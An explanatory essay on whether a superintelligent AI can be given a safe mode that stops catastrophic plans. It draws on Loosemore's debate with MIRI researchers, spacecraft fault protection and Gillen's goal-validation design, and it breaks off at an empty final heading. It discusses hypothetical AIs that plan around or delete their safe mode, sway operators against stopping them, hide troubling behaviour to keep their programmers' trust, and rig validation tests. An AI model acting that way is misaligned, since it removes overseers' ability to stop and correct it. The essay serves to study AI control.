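# Whether a superintelligent AI can be given a safe mode that overrides a catastrophic plan

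## What a safe mode for an AI would be

A safe mode is a second pattern of behaviour that an AI system would switch to when pursuing its ordinary goal was about to cause a catastrophe. The system might shut down, or it might pause and ask. People usually propose a safe mode in reply to a warning about superintelligence, meaning an AI system much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and persuasion. The warning is that the makers of such a system could give it a goal that sounds harmless but, as written, favours something terrible. In an example from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies these risks, a machine with the goal of maximising human happiness rewires people's brains because that is easier than improving their lives.

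Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacked such warnings as logically incoherent. A longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, appeared on the discussion site LessWrong and drew a long argument in the comments. There he asked readers to picture a superintelligent gardener whose goal is to pick some strawberries. The part of the system that turns goals into actions concludes, with certainty, that it must use a flamethrower. Everything else the gardener knows indicates that the plan is wrong. It predicts that only smears of charcoal will reach the kitchen, and it can hear the people there protesting.

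Loosemore named going into safe mode as one thing the gardener could do about this. He was answering the objection that it could do nothing, because an AI free to rewrite its goals would be dangerous in a different way. He then turned to the case that interested him more, a gardener that has no safe mode, sees the absurdity and carries on regardless. He thought no superintelligence would do that.

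### Objectives, utility and plans

The gardener's main objective is whatever its designers or its training put into it, which may differ from what the designers meant. Suppose they meant "bring us some strawberries to eat" but wrote something that amounts to "get as many strawberries as possible off their plants within the hour". A plan is a sequence of steps that the system expects to serve the objective. Loosemore describes and criticises a kind of design in which one component breaks a goal into subgoals and a utility function scores the results. A utility function gives each state of the world a number, higher for states the system is set to prefer.

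Actions have uncertain results, so the system needs a way to compare gambles. It multiplies the score of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, given the action, and adds up the products. The total is the action's expected utility:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

In an invented example, the utility function gives one point for every strawberry removed from its plant. If the gardener picks by hand, it has a 90% chance of getting 40 strawberries and a 10% chance that rain stops it at 10, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = 37. The flamethrower has an 80% chance of stripping 60 strawberries from the plants and a 20% chance of jamming and stripping none, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 48. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore uses the flamethrower. It calculates correctly and correctly predicts that the strawberries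 will be burnt to charcoal, but the utility function has no term for whether anyone can eat them. If the designers had given points only for edible strawberries, the flamethrower would have scored 0 and the same agent would have picked by hand.

The gardener could also stop to ask. If asking uses up most of the hour, the gardener might expect 10 strawberries from it, and the function ranks it last. A safe mode therefore cannot just be another action scored like the rest. Something has to make the AI choose it when the scoring rule ranks another action higher.

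Future systems need not contain an explicit rule of this sort. Loosemore complains that the warnings assume one, and he favours designs in which many weak constraints jointly determine the outcome, rather than a single number. In such a system, the protests from the kitchen would affect the choice of plan from the start. The concept of utility is still useful because it can describe what an agent's choices favour without implying anything about its code.

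### What the phrase borrows from engineering

Spacecraft already have safe modes. On April 4, 2025, Juno, a NASA probe orbiting Jupiter, entered safe mode twice during one close pass. JPL, which manages the mission, reports in *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025) that the spacecraft rebooted its computer, turned off nonessential functions and pointed its antenna toward Earth. Early indications were that both events happened in Jupiter's radiation belts, where high-energy particles can upset electronics. Juno had by then entered safe mode unexpectedly four times since arriving in 2016, and it recovered full capability every time.

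Morgan explains how a spacecraft enters safe mode in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*. A program called a monitor compares a measurement with a value that engineers set in advance. It may also count consecutive bad readings so that a brief glitch does not trigger a response. If the fault lasts, the monitor requests a response that engineers wrote beforehand. The general-purpose response stops the current command sequence, powers off nonessential equipment, turns the spacecraft to an orientation that keeps its temperature safe, and sets up a radio link. This gives the team on the ground time to find the cause.

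A trigger of this kind can be little more than a counter. The radio on Perseverance, NASA's Mars rover, sends regular pings to the main computer, and each ping resets a count. On October 30, 2026, the pings stopped. After 25 missed pings, or about 100 seconds, the computer turned on the backup radio and put the rover in safe mode, according to Discover Magazine's *Science on Mars Paused as NASA Investigates Mysterious Issue* (2026).

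NASA's software handbook defines a safe state as one in which the spacecraft has a stable temperature and orientation, generates at least the power it needs, transmits a signal, and can receive commands but doesn't immediately need any to stay healthy. The craft should be able to stay in this state until the next planned contacts, and the handbook gives 14 days as a typical figure. The handbook also recommends that if the computer keeps failing to restart, each new attempt should rely less on what it had stored before the fault, because after repeated failures engineers have to presume that all of the earlier software state is suspect.

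### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI's safe mode would follow the same outline but deal with a different kind of fault. When radiation upsets a spacecraft's computer, the stored response can restore a design that was sound to begin with. The gardener's planner is working as its designers wrote it, and the error is in the design itself. Morgan notes that designers usually do not require on-board fault protection to guard against errors in hardware or software design, which are the main errors an AI's safe mode would be meant to handle.

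Spacecraft also provide some evidence of what happens when a fault reaches the fallback itself:

- NASA lost its Lewis spacecraft because of a technically flawed safe mode, and NASA's investigators added that the operations team had relied on it although it was unproven.
- Lunar Trailblazer, a $72 million probe that NASA launched in February 2025, had software that pointed its solar panels directly away from the Sun. A review panel found that many erroneous actions by its on-board fault management also contributed to the loss, as NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026) reports.
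- In February 2026 a fault on one of the two European Proba-3 satellites made it lose its orientation and, in the European Space Agency's account, "prevented the entry into safe mode", according to NDTV's *Europe's Sun-Observation Satellite Loses Contact With Ground Control* (2026).

Backups can share a weakness. After the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter launched, engineers found that a solar flare could corrupt all of its redundant file systems at once because they were identical. According to NASA, the spacecraft might have needed those files to enter safe mode. An AI would have a similar problem if it used the same faulty understanding of its goal both to make a plan and to check it.

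These were accidents, though, and none of the spacecraft could plan around its own safe mode. Perseverance's radio has no way to plan a stream of false pings that would keep the computer from switching it off, but a superintelligent AI could plan something equivalent. If it knew that a safe mode existed, it could estimate what would trigger that mode and how much stopping would set back the main objective, and choose its actions accordingly. Ordinary fault protection has to handle chance and human error, but an AI's safe mode might also have to handle a capable planner whose best-scoring plan avoids it.

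### What the fallback needs

Any version of the proposal needs a trigger, the event or judgement that switches the system from its main objective to the fallback. Loosemore suggests "checking code", a separate part of the program that would step in at any hint of a mismatch between the AI's plan and what its programmers were now saying they intended. A trigger fails if the catastrophic plan passes the trigger's test. For example, the description of the plan that the programmers see might leave out the flamethrower.

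The fallback has to leave the system in a safe state. Juno can point its antenna at Earth and wait, but an AI that stops in the middle of a task may leave a dangerous process uncontrolled, or leave subagents (other systems it created or directs) still working on the plan.

The fallback must also take priority over the main objective whenever the two conflict. Priority fails if the system can trade the fallback off against other gains, or can follow its wording while defeating its purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that is set to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code and might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore, answering Yudkowsky and others, asks why a machine with orders to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them before consulting them. He thinks this could happen only if the designers had put efficiency above every other directive,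 and he calls reordering the directives a trivial change. His reply works if the order to consult ranks above everything else and covers the rewiring. The two sides disagree about whether designers can arrange that. Spacecraft offer no precedent for unconditional priority. Morgan writes that during critical events the safety of the craft ranks below completing the event, because a missed chance to reach a planet or moon may not come again.

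Persistence means that the fallback still works after the system has modified itself, copied itself or built other systems. While a probe's software changes when its operators send an update, a superintelligence might rewrite its own many times, and persistence fails if any later version, or any system it builds, lacks the fallback. Loosemore expects self-modification to help, because an AI that detected the contradiction in its design would repair it and so make itself safe. But an AI could also use this ability to remove its safe mode if it judged the safe mode to be the defect.

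### Who or what invokes it

Loosemore's gardener would invoke the fallback itself, so no human would have to notice a problem first. This matters if the system acts faster than people can follow. However, the fallback works only if the AI judges its own plan correctly and has some reason to act on that judgement.

Alternatively, people could decide when to tell the AI to stop. Mission controllers sometimes do this with spacecraft, as they once did with the Mars rover Spirit. The operators, rather than the AI, must then recognise the catastrophe in time, and the AI must comply with their instruction. An AI that is more persuasive than its operators could also influence whether they send the instruction at all.

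An outside mechanism could also stop the AI without its cooperation, such as a timer that cuts the power unless someone renews it, or a monitoring program on separate hardware. Perseverance's computer can likewise replace the rover's radio without relying on the radio itself. But that computer is more capable than the radio, whereas a mechanism guarding a superintelligence would almost certainly be much simpler than the AI. The mechanism would have to be out of the AI's reach and act before the AI could move its work to hardware that the mechanism did not control.

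A system can enter safe mode automatically but need a human command to leave it. In October 2016 a software monitor set off a reboot of Juno's computer, and the spacecraft went into safe mode. It stayed there until mission controllers commanded it to leave six days later, according to JPL's *NASA's Juno Mission Exits Safe Mode, Performs Trim Maneuver*. An AI that could decide for itself when to leave safe mode would have a much weaker safeguard than Juno's, because it would use the same judgement that produced the bad plan to decide when to resume it.

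It is easy to give almost any program a stop command. The hard question is whether a system more capable than its makers would still carry out the command when its main objective favours the catastrophic plan, it predicts that stopping would hinder that objective, and its makers may no longer be able to force it to stop.

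## Whether an AI that sees its plan is catastrophic has a reason to stop

Loosemore thinks a superintelligence would give up a plan like the flamethrower even without a safe mode, because it would realise that its reasoning had gone wrong and repair the fault. A safe mode would then be a backup for something the system would do anyway. His critics reply that an AI can know that its makers regard a plan as a disaster and still have no reason to drop it. They think intelligence alone doesn't supply that reason, so designers have to build it in.

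### The argument from fallibility

Loosemore makes his case against the machine that rewires people's brains to make them happy, which he calls the Maverick Nanny. His argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence knows that its own reasoning can go wrong.
2. It knows that its makers object to the plan, and that the plan conflicts with a great deal of other evidence.
3. If it goes ahead anyway, it is acting as though its planner could not be mistaken. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
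4. The doctrine contradicts what the system knows about itself, so a system that follows it is incoherent.
5. A superintelligence would notice the contradiction and change its own design to remove it, which would make it safe.

Few people would dispute that such a system would know it can make mistakes. Loosemore says its abstract concepts would have imprecise boundaries and its probabilities would contain errors. It would also have to cut some searches short for lack of time and memory, so its conclusion might depend on where it stopped. He imagines the Nanny's programmers telling it all this and adding that the brain-rewiring plan is a clear example of such an error. He says warnings about this kind of AI catastrophe make sense only if the machine answers that it doesn't care.

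He expects the redesigned system to take in as much context as it can before it acts, and to put its checking code in the most secure place it can find.

### Logic and weak constraints

Loosemore traces the warnings to one picture of how an AI works, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. Such a system stores its knowledge in separate symbols that each stand for something in the world. Rules of logic join the symbols into statements, each with a degree of truth, and a planner uses these statements to maximise expected utility. Loosemore criticises people who imagine such systems for also assuming that nothing can revise a conclusion once the system has reached it.

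The critics have a particular design in mind. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm state that they are discussing an AI whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs. They compare it to a genie that recognises only precise rules. Loosemore takes the genie's literalness as proof that they accept the doctrine.

His alternative is a "swarm relaxation" system. Its basic elements need not stand for anything individually, and each affects its neighbours through weak constraints, which are conditions the system tries to meet but can break if others outweigh them. The elements keep adjusting to one another until, together, they satisfy the constraints about as well as they can. A gardener of this type might have constraints that the fruit be edible, the plants survive, the people in the kitchen be content and the work be quick. The flamethrower satisfies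 only the last, so the gardener would be unlikely to settle on it. No single badly written goal could ruin the result, because the system's motivation is spread across all the constraints.

Loosemore classes people as swarm relaxation systems, so he says that about seven billion such systems work at a human level, while no logical AI does. In the longer version of the paper, he grants that nobody has built an artificial one. The human examples also don't show that such systems are safe, since people have often carried out terrible plans despite loud protests.

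On LessWrong, Loosemore challenged his critics to describe any failure that could get past a system using a massive number of constraints. A commenter replied that a system required to meet every constraint might do nothing at all. The commenter added that each constraint needs a strength, and that if the strengths were set badly, the system could give too much weight to the few people who want humanity to die out. They also compared the design to a market, where billions of participants each apply their own constraints and the outcome can still be stupid. Loosemore's challenge is a reasonable answer to any single story about flamethrowers or brain-rewiring, but it doesn't show that the builders would have included the right constraints.

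### The dispute over smiley faces

The argument began before Loosemore. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines learned into more powerful machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that a superintelligence might find that microscopic smiley faces also registered as happiness, and fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard replied in 2006 that this AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Loosemore thinks this reply is quite reasonable, and his own argument is a more general form of it.

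Yudkowsky answered Hibbard in *Magical Categories* (2008). He agreed that telling the two pictures apart is trivial, since a program can simply compare their pixels. Deciding whether both belong in the category "smile" is a different task, because it requires a rule, and many rules fit the same training examples. He gave a calculation to show how many. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept sorts every possible image into "yes" or "no", so the number of possible concepts is

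2^(2^65,536).

Each labelled image rules out half of the concepts that remain. The trainers would have to label every possible image to narrow them down to one by examples alone. A learning system therefore has to favour some concepts over others before it sees any data, and the ones it favours may not be the ones its makers intended. If the training set contains smiles, frowns, cats and boats, a concept that includes molecular smileys fits it exactly as well as one that leaves them out.

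Yudkowsky and Hibbard had argued about this by email before the essay appeared. In the exchange, which Yudkowsky continued under the heading *Two draft papers*, he said the problem was general to learning from labelled examples and rewards, and that one can always appeal to some unspecified better algorithm. Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had shown no general problem, only examples of primitive systems that fail trivially. Hibbard has the stronger argument on this point, because a superintelligence would presumably have an excellent concept of a human smile. The calculation in the later essay doesn't change that, because it counts every conceivable concept, including vast numbers that no sensible learner would consider.

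But *Magical Categories* also covers the case where the AI learns exactly the concept Hibbard asked for, which includes every human facial expression he would call a smile and nothing else. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix people's faces into permanent smiles and copy them. This AI is clever enough to control the galaxy and recognises smiles perfectly, so the contradiction that Hibbard found is gone, but the outcome is still horrible.

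Yudkowsky (2011) argued in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* that competent programmers resist this conclusion because they picture the AI as a ghost in the machine that looks over the instructions in its code and declines to follow any that seem wrong. His essay *Ghosts in the Machine* describes a beginner whose program printed the total price of some apples and carrots before calculating it, and so kept printing zeros. When his tutor explained why, the student protested that the right order was logical and the computer should have rearranged the lines. But a computer does this only if someone has written code to do it.

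Loosemore answers that no ghost is necessary, because a separate piece of code could check the plan. Yudkowsky had called such a check "an extremely good idea", but cautioned that programmers can get the checking code wrong too. Even an instruction to do what they mean has to take some definite form inside the machine, and that form may not match what they mean. The two men agree that an AI could review its own plans, but disagree about how likely its makers are to write a review that works.

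### Knowing and caring

In 2013 Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, summed up the main objection as "The genie knows, but doesn't care." He was answering an earlier statement of Loosemore's view, that any AI confused enough to mistake a dopamine drip for human happiness would be too stupid to become powerful. Bensinger replied that the AI need not be confused. A superintelligence might understand what people meant by a wish better than they did themselves, but whether it acts on that understanding depends on what it is trying to achieve.

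A commenter called Furcas used this point against the paper in a LessWrong thread, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* Furcas agreed that the doctrine was crazy but denied that Yudkowsky and his colleagues believed it. Furcas argued that the AI they describe would listen to the protests, update its beliefs and conclude that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. It would still carry on, because the goal they had given it was to make people happy, not to do what the programmers wanted. Loosemore replied that Steve Omohundro, another researcher he had criticised, had readily accepted in person that the doctrine was implicit in the AIs they were all discussing.

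The doctrine can mean two things. Another participant in the thread pointed out that an AI might do something stupid because it believed its conclusion was correct, or it might recognise the stupidity and act anyway because of its design. Loosemore said he had always meant the second and saw little difference between them. But the difference matters a great deal to his argument. An AI that believes it is infallible contradicts itself if it also knows it can err, but a fixed goal isn't a belief, so nothing the AI knows can contradict it. One commenter suggested "goal infallibility" as a better name, since the AI can doubt every conclusion it reaches about the world but its goal isn't the kind of thing it has doubts about.

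People are in a similar position with evolution. MIRI's research agenda, which Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, notes that natural selection in some sense "intended" sex for reproduction. People who learn this don't conclude that contraception is abhorrent. They understand the process that made them and feel no need to serve its purposes. This example is awkward for Loosemore because his evidence is these same seven billion people, whom he describes as swarm relaxation systems.

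The objection also applies to the last step of his argument, in which the AI repairs itself. When an AI rewrites its own code, its present code determines what counts as an improvement. The AI has a reason to drop a subgoal that turns out not to serve its larger goal, but no such reason to drop the larger goal. One contributor to the thread observed that rewriting a goal because it is false would require a higher-priority goal of truth. Bensinger considered telling a young AI to adopt better values once it was clever enough to understand them. The programmers would still have to specify what "better" meant before they had a superintelligence to help them.

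Loosemore's best answer is that an AI that ignores overwhelming evidence about the dopamine plan probably made similar mistakes throughout its development, and so could never have learned enough to become superintelligent. This is a good argument against a planner that ignores evidence in general, but the AI that Furcas describes ignores none. It correctly predicts that people will hate the drip, and that accuracy would help it learn as well as any other system does.

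The AI's makers might not notice the problem early in its development either. The smile-maximiser in *Magical Categories* behaves well as long as pleasing people is its only way to get smiles. One reader added that it might also hide any disturbing behaviour, because it would value its programmers' trust much more than the few smiles it could collect early on.

### Is there a contradiction in the flamethrower plan?

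Loosemore's argument works if the gardener's goal is to bring people strawberries they can eat. If its planner somehow settles on the flamethrower, the gardener has a reason to stop, because it knows that charcoal is not food and so the plan fails by its own standard.

It doesn't work if the utility function gives a point for every strawberry removed from its plant. In the worked example above, this gardener expected 48 points from the flamethrower and 37 from picking by hand. Suppose it now thinks there is a 30% chance that its planner has made an error and that the flamethrower will score nothing. The flamethrower's expected utility falls to 0.7 × 48 = 33.6, so the gardener picks by hand. If it puts the chance of error at only 10%, the flamethrower's expected utility is 43.2, and the gardener burns the plants. The break-even chance of error is 1 − 37/48, or about 23%.

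So self-doubt can make the gardener stop, but only if it doubts how many strawberries will come off. It could settle that doubt by trying the flamethrower on one plant and then use it on the rest. The people in the kitchen object to the charcoal, not the number, and charcoal doesn't affect the score.

Loosemore's account falls between these two cases. He blames the mechanism that turns the goal into actions, which implies that the real goal was sound and the mechanism garbled it. His critics say the goal is whatever the mechanism works toward. One of them argued in the thread that every goal system ultimately rests on some procedure, and that this procedure is what the AI values. An opponent replied that this definition is too broad. If a paperclip-making machine crashes, it has followed its code to the end, but nobody says that crashing was its goal.

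Both uses of the word are defensible. Whichever we use, what the gardener will do depends on whether it contains a record of the intended goal separate from the procedure, whether anything compares the two, and whether the result of that comparison can change its behavior.

Someone could add a rule requiring the gardener to stop whenever a plan clashed with everything it knew about the subject. A commenter on LessWrong asked how such a rule would treat a cure for ageing. We know that human beings grow old and die, so the AI might decide that immortality was contradictory and refuse to help. To allow the cure and forbid the flamethrower, the rule has to distinguish strange results that people want from those they don't. That requires an account of what people want, which the designers had trouble writing down in the first place.

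The challenge is less damaging if the fallback is to ask a question instead of refusing. The gardener could ask people about both plans, and they would say no to the flamethrower and yes to the cure. A false alarm would then take some time and attention, although a system that works on many unusual problems might raise a lot of them.

### Whether the reason to stop can be part of the design

Loosemore's defenders say that his critics generalise from one design to all minds. They argue that an AI can ignore what it knows about people's wishes only if something separates its goals from its knowledge, and that designers choose whether to build that barrier. In a system that handles everything in the same way, a goal that clashed with the rest would come under pressure like any other inconsistent item. The critics think that the connection is what has to be added, because facts about what people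 do with strawberries don't affect the choice of plan until something in the design makes them matter. The critics' description fits an expected-utility maximiser, where goals and knowledge are separate unless engineers connect them, while the defenders' description fits a system of weak constraints, where the two are connected from the start.

A safe mode is one way to connect an AI's recognition that its plan is catastrophic to a decision to stop. Loosemore had suggested it himself, and one of his defenders complained that MIRI seemed never to have considered it. The defender said an AI could enter a safety mode when it met a contradiction, provided that someone had designed it to. Another contributor to the thread said that any such feature must override the machine's ostensible purpose, as "even the humble off switch" does. The AI would then stop because its designers gave it a rule to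 stop, not because continuing would be incoherent. This claim is more modest than the paper's and much easier to defend.

Loosemore also suggested making friendliness to humans an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with something else, rather than a terminal goal, which it pursues for its own sake. The AI would then revise its idea of friendliness when the evidence went against it. Asked what the terminal goal would be, he proposed a long, vague and generous statement that warned against extremes. His questioner said this came close to telling the machine to "do it right". Loosemore added that he didn't think goals written as sentences would work anyway, and that he would rather give no goal special status and rely on a large number of constraints.

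By the end of these exchanges the two sides had conceded a good deal:

- Loosemore accepted that certain planners "absolutely would" behave in the ways he had ridiculed. He was not worried about them, because he thought they would never reach superintelligence.
- Yudkowsky accepted that an AI should check its plans with its programmers.
- One of Loosemore's critics accepted that a program could compare its goal with its model of the world, and said that the open question was how.

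Loosemore also asked his readers to assume that the makers had done their best, so if a simple change would prevent a failure, they would already have made it. His critics answered that anyone can fix a failure after someone has described it, but the makers of a superintelligence would have to find the important failures in advance. The critics are right on this point. The makers can give the AI a reason to stop, but they can't count on its intelligence to produce one they left out.

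### What language models changed

In 2014, both sides were arguing about machines that nobody had built. Large language models later gave them real systems to examine. Nobody writes a utility function for such a model by hand. It learns from data, within one neural network, both what people mean and how to respond to them. In that respect it is closer to Loosemore's swarm than to his logical AI.

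Matthew Barnett argued that this should change MIRI's mind about part of the problem. He distinguished specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from getting an AI to care about that function. He agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to fail to understand human values, but he collected passages to show that its researchers had expected both tasks to be hard. In a 2017 talk, for example, Nate Soares of MIRI described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because it was instructed to fill a cauldron, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, generally does what its users intend and gives sensible answers to ethical questions. He thought people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as an adequate substitute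 for human judgement.

GPT-4's answers matter because people can see them. A superintelligence that understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 gives its judgment when asked. Having such judgments available would be progress toward a safe mode, because the designers would no longer have to define "catastrophic" from scratch.

In Barnett's summary, which he warned might be a caricature, MIRI's researchers replied that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care. Soares had written that most of the difficulty lay in pointing a powerful mind at any goal at all, and much less of it in choosing the goal. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language this well before it could match people at science in general. The timing matters to their argument because if machines had learned to understand people only on the verge of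 superintelligence, there would have been no time to use that understanding to make them safe.

In LessWrong's review of its 2023 posts, which ended in February 2025, Seth Herd called Barnett's post extremely important but poorly executed, and thought the debate after it had made essentially no progress. Barnett restated his claim more carefully. He wrote that people had expected a general AI to follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, but that current language models usually don't do this and instead act as the user intended. This goes further than saying that the models understand English, because it concerns how they act on that understanding.

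Language models are evidence against the picture of AI that Loosemore attacked, and they support him in one respect, since they can absorb a great deal of context and act on it without anyone having written out the right goal. They give less support to his claim that a system that knows what people want will also be motivated to act on it. Developers usually train a language model to predict text first, and that stage gives it most of its knowledge of what people want. Much of the motive to act on that knowledge comes from further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which a model trained only to predict text doesn't reliably do.

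Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. GPT-4's good behaviour also comes from situations in which doing what people meant helped it do well in training. The smile-maximiser would have behaved equally well at that stage. Its behaviour changed only when it could achieve its goal without pleasing anyone, and GPT-4 was never in that position.

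## How the system would detect that its plan is catastrophic

A rule that makes the gardener stop when its plan is catastrophic needs a test for "catastrophic". If the designers could define catastrophe exactly, in terms a machine could apply to any plan, they could put the definition in the main objective by subtracting an enormous number from the score of every catastrophic outcome. The planner would then reject such plans by itself, and the safe mode would be unnecessary. If the designers can't write the definition, the test will have gaps, possibly the same ones as the objective.

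Designers could avoid the problem by letting a person decide when to stop the system, or by stopping it as soon as it gains a dangerous capability. But a system that has to judge its own plans needs a test, and an incomplete test can still help if it covers something the objective leaves out. The gardener's designers forgot to say that the strawberries should be edible, but they might still have written a separate rule that nothing in the garden should catch fire. That rule would block a plan that used a flamethrower, though not one that poisoned the soil.

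A rule against starting fires works better as a separate check on the finished plan than as part of the objective. If the designers add it to the objective, the planner looks for the best plan that starts no fire, and may find one that uses acid and is just as bad. With a separate check, a fire in the finished plan shows that the objective has a gap, and the system can stop before it searches for other harmful plans that the gap allows.

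### Holding back part of the goal

In *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, posted on LessWrong on January 22, 2025, Jeremy Gillen turned this idea into a design for an agent. Gillen, an independent researcher who used to work at MIRI, said the design probably had fatal flaws. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it.

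Gillen borrowed the method from machine learning. Developers train a model on part of their data and hold back the rest as a validation set. A model that has only learned the quirks of its training examples scores well on those and badly on the validation set, which is how developers detect overfitting. He thought a plan that exploits a loophole in its goal was a similar mistake, so a similar test might expose it.

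Developers can hold data back because they have more than they need. A goal like "bring me some coffee" is a single short statement, so there is nothing to hold back. Gillen therefore proposes that designers first write many descriptions of what people want. These cover the result, the kind of plan that should produce it and the consequences that should follow, at several levels of detail. The designers then divide the descriptions into a target goal, which the planner tries to achieve, and a validation goal, which they withhold from it.

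In his coffee example, the target goal is that the user has hot coffee on their desk in five minutes. The validation goal includes these conditions:

- The building uses normal amounts of energy, water and gas.
- There are no loud noises in the house during the five minutes.
- The number of people in the house stays the same, and so does the number expected to visit over the next week.
- People nearby spend about as much money as usual.
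- No information that anyone could act on leaves the building.
- The coffee comes from the kettle in the kitchen and the grounds in the cupboard.

The planner might try to get everyone except the user out of the house so that nobody can interfere. This plan would achieve the target but change the number of people in the house, so it would fail validation. The planner would have no incentive to hide the change, because the headcount isn't part of its goal. For the same reason, a plan that passes is some evidence that the target goal was good enough.

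Gillen pointed out that designers could spoil the test by rewriting the goal after every failure until some plan passed, which would amount to training on the validation set. He thought a more serious problem was that a clever planner might know its plan would be checked, and would then treat the check as another obstacle to getting the coffee.

### Building the test into what the agent wants

To deal with a planner that knows about the check, Gillen made the check part of the agent's goal. He used what he calls a fact-conditional goal, and gave the deliberately odd example of an agent that wants diamonds if all swans are white and knowledge if they aren't. The agent in his scheme wants the target goal if that goal is correctly specified, and otherwise wants to shut down. The scheme works as follows:

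1. The designers write a target goal, g, and a validation goal, q.
2. They add a statement, h, to the agent's model of the world. It says that g is correctly specified.
3. They give the agent the overall goal "g if h is true, otherwise shutdown".
4. The agent doesn't yet know whether h is true, so it has a reason to find out. It works out which plan its planner would produce if g were the only goal, and predicts whether that plan would also satisfy q.
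5. If the plan satisfies q, the agent pursues g. If it doesn't, the agent shuts down.

The plan in step 4 has to come from a planner that doesn't know about the test and believes its plan will be carried out immediately. Gillen says the scheme depends on this assumption. He thinks it is reasonable because game-playing programs already predict opponents without giving the simulated opponent any knowledge of its real situation.

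A commenter described how a small mismatch between the imagined world and the real one could still cause trouble. Suppose the agent plans for an imaginary copy of the world in which its own code contains no check, and one of its plans edits that code at a certain position. The real code is longer because it includes the check, so the same keystrokes might delete part of the check instead.

### Why the agent must not want to influence the result

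An agent that prefers one test result to another might rig the test. To prevent this, Gillen proposes making h a fixed fact, like a past event, that the agent can discover but can't change. Similarly, a patient hopes for a negative result on a medical test but doesn't tamper with the sample, because the treatment they need depends on whether they have the disease.

For example, suppose that if h is true, making coffee is worth 10 points to the agent and shutting down is worth nothing. If h is false, making coffee is worth nothing and shutting down is worth 5. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that h is true, and an honest test would settle the question. If it runs the honest test, it expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 points. If it rigs the test to pass, it always makes coffee and expects only 9 points, because coffee is worth nothing to it in the 10% of cases where h is false.

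Now suppose the designers make a mistake, and h ends up meaning "the test came out positive". The agent can make h true by rigging the test, and then coffee is worth 10 points for certain. Gillen guards against this mistake by giving shutdown a higher value than the target goal. The table shows what the agent expects from each choice.

| Agent's choice | h is a fixed fact, shutdown worth 5 | h is the test result, shutdown worth 5 | h is the test result, shutdown worth 20 |
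|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test honestly | 9.5 | 9.5 | 11 |
| Rig it to pass | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Rig it to fail | 0.5 | 5 | 20 |

If shutdown is given the higher value, an agent that can rig the test rigs it to fail and shuts down. The agent is useless, but the designers find out that something is wrong and the bad plan never starts. However, this also gives the faulty agent a reason to seek shutdown. One commenter joked that it might keep making copies of itself so that it could shut those down too.

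Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who posts as EJT, doubted that the agent would leave the test alone. He asked whether it would need false beliefs about its power to affect the result. Gillen replied that the agent would know it could cheat but wouldn't want to.

Thornley then argued from the agent's preferences. A useful agent must prefer some plans to others, so suppose a good plan and a better one both pass. If the agent can compare every pair of options consistently, it can't be indifferent between shutdown and each of these plans. If it is indifferent between shutdown and the good plan, it prefers the better plan to shutdown and might try to help that plan pass. If it is indifferent between shutdown and the better plan, it prefers shutdown to the good plan and might try to make that plan fail. He suggested giving the agent no preference between passing and failing, which requires incomplete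 preferences.

He also thought the medical comparison assumed too much. Patients want accurate results because they want to be well, whereas the agent would want an accurate result only if it already cared about what people really meant. Gillen answered that the overall goal makes the truth about h useful to the agent even when g is badly written, and that the agent, like a patient, may prefer one result without tampering to get it.

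Gillen's reply holds in the table's first column, where the agent loses points by cheating. Thornley's worry applies to the second. Which of them is right about a real system depends on whether its designers can tie h to a fixed fact inside an advanced AI's model of the world, which Gillen himself says could be very difficult. Even if they succeed, the agent learns only whether its plan satisfies q, so an agent that isn't cheating will still go ahead with a catastrophe that q doesn't cover.

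### Good plans that look like bad ones

The coffee test would also reject some harmless plans, such as ordering a better coffee from the café next door, because the agent would send a message out of the building, spend money and leave the kettle cold.

The cure for ageing raised the same problem, which Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, described in general terms in a comment on Gillen's post. People call an unexpected solution clever if they like the result and a loophole if they don't, but he saw no structural difference between the two, so a system that blocks loopholes will also block some clever solutions.

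Gillen replied that a loophole differs from a clever plan because it exploits a gap between the written goal and the real one. If the validation goal contains only things people want, a clever plan should pass. Byrnes had no complaint about conditions that people want for their own sake, but he objected to those that merely describe the solution people expect, because they rule out the surprising solutions that are the point of asking a cleverer system. Gillen agreed that his post had perhaps included too many such descriptions. The kettle is a clear example, since hardly anyone who asks for coffee cares which kettle boils the water.

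Byrnes approved of splitting the goal in two as long as a shutdown had consequences for the people who wrote the goal. He said they should start the design again, and perhaps someone should lose their job. He quoted Richard Feynman's 1986 account of the Space Shuttle's software, which described an independent group that tested the finished programs as a hostile customer might. Any error the group found was considered very serious, and its origin had to be studied. Feynman wrote that such errors had been found only about six times. A safe mode run by an organisation like this would be much more useful than one whose operators clear the alarm and restart.

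### False alarms and missed catastrophes

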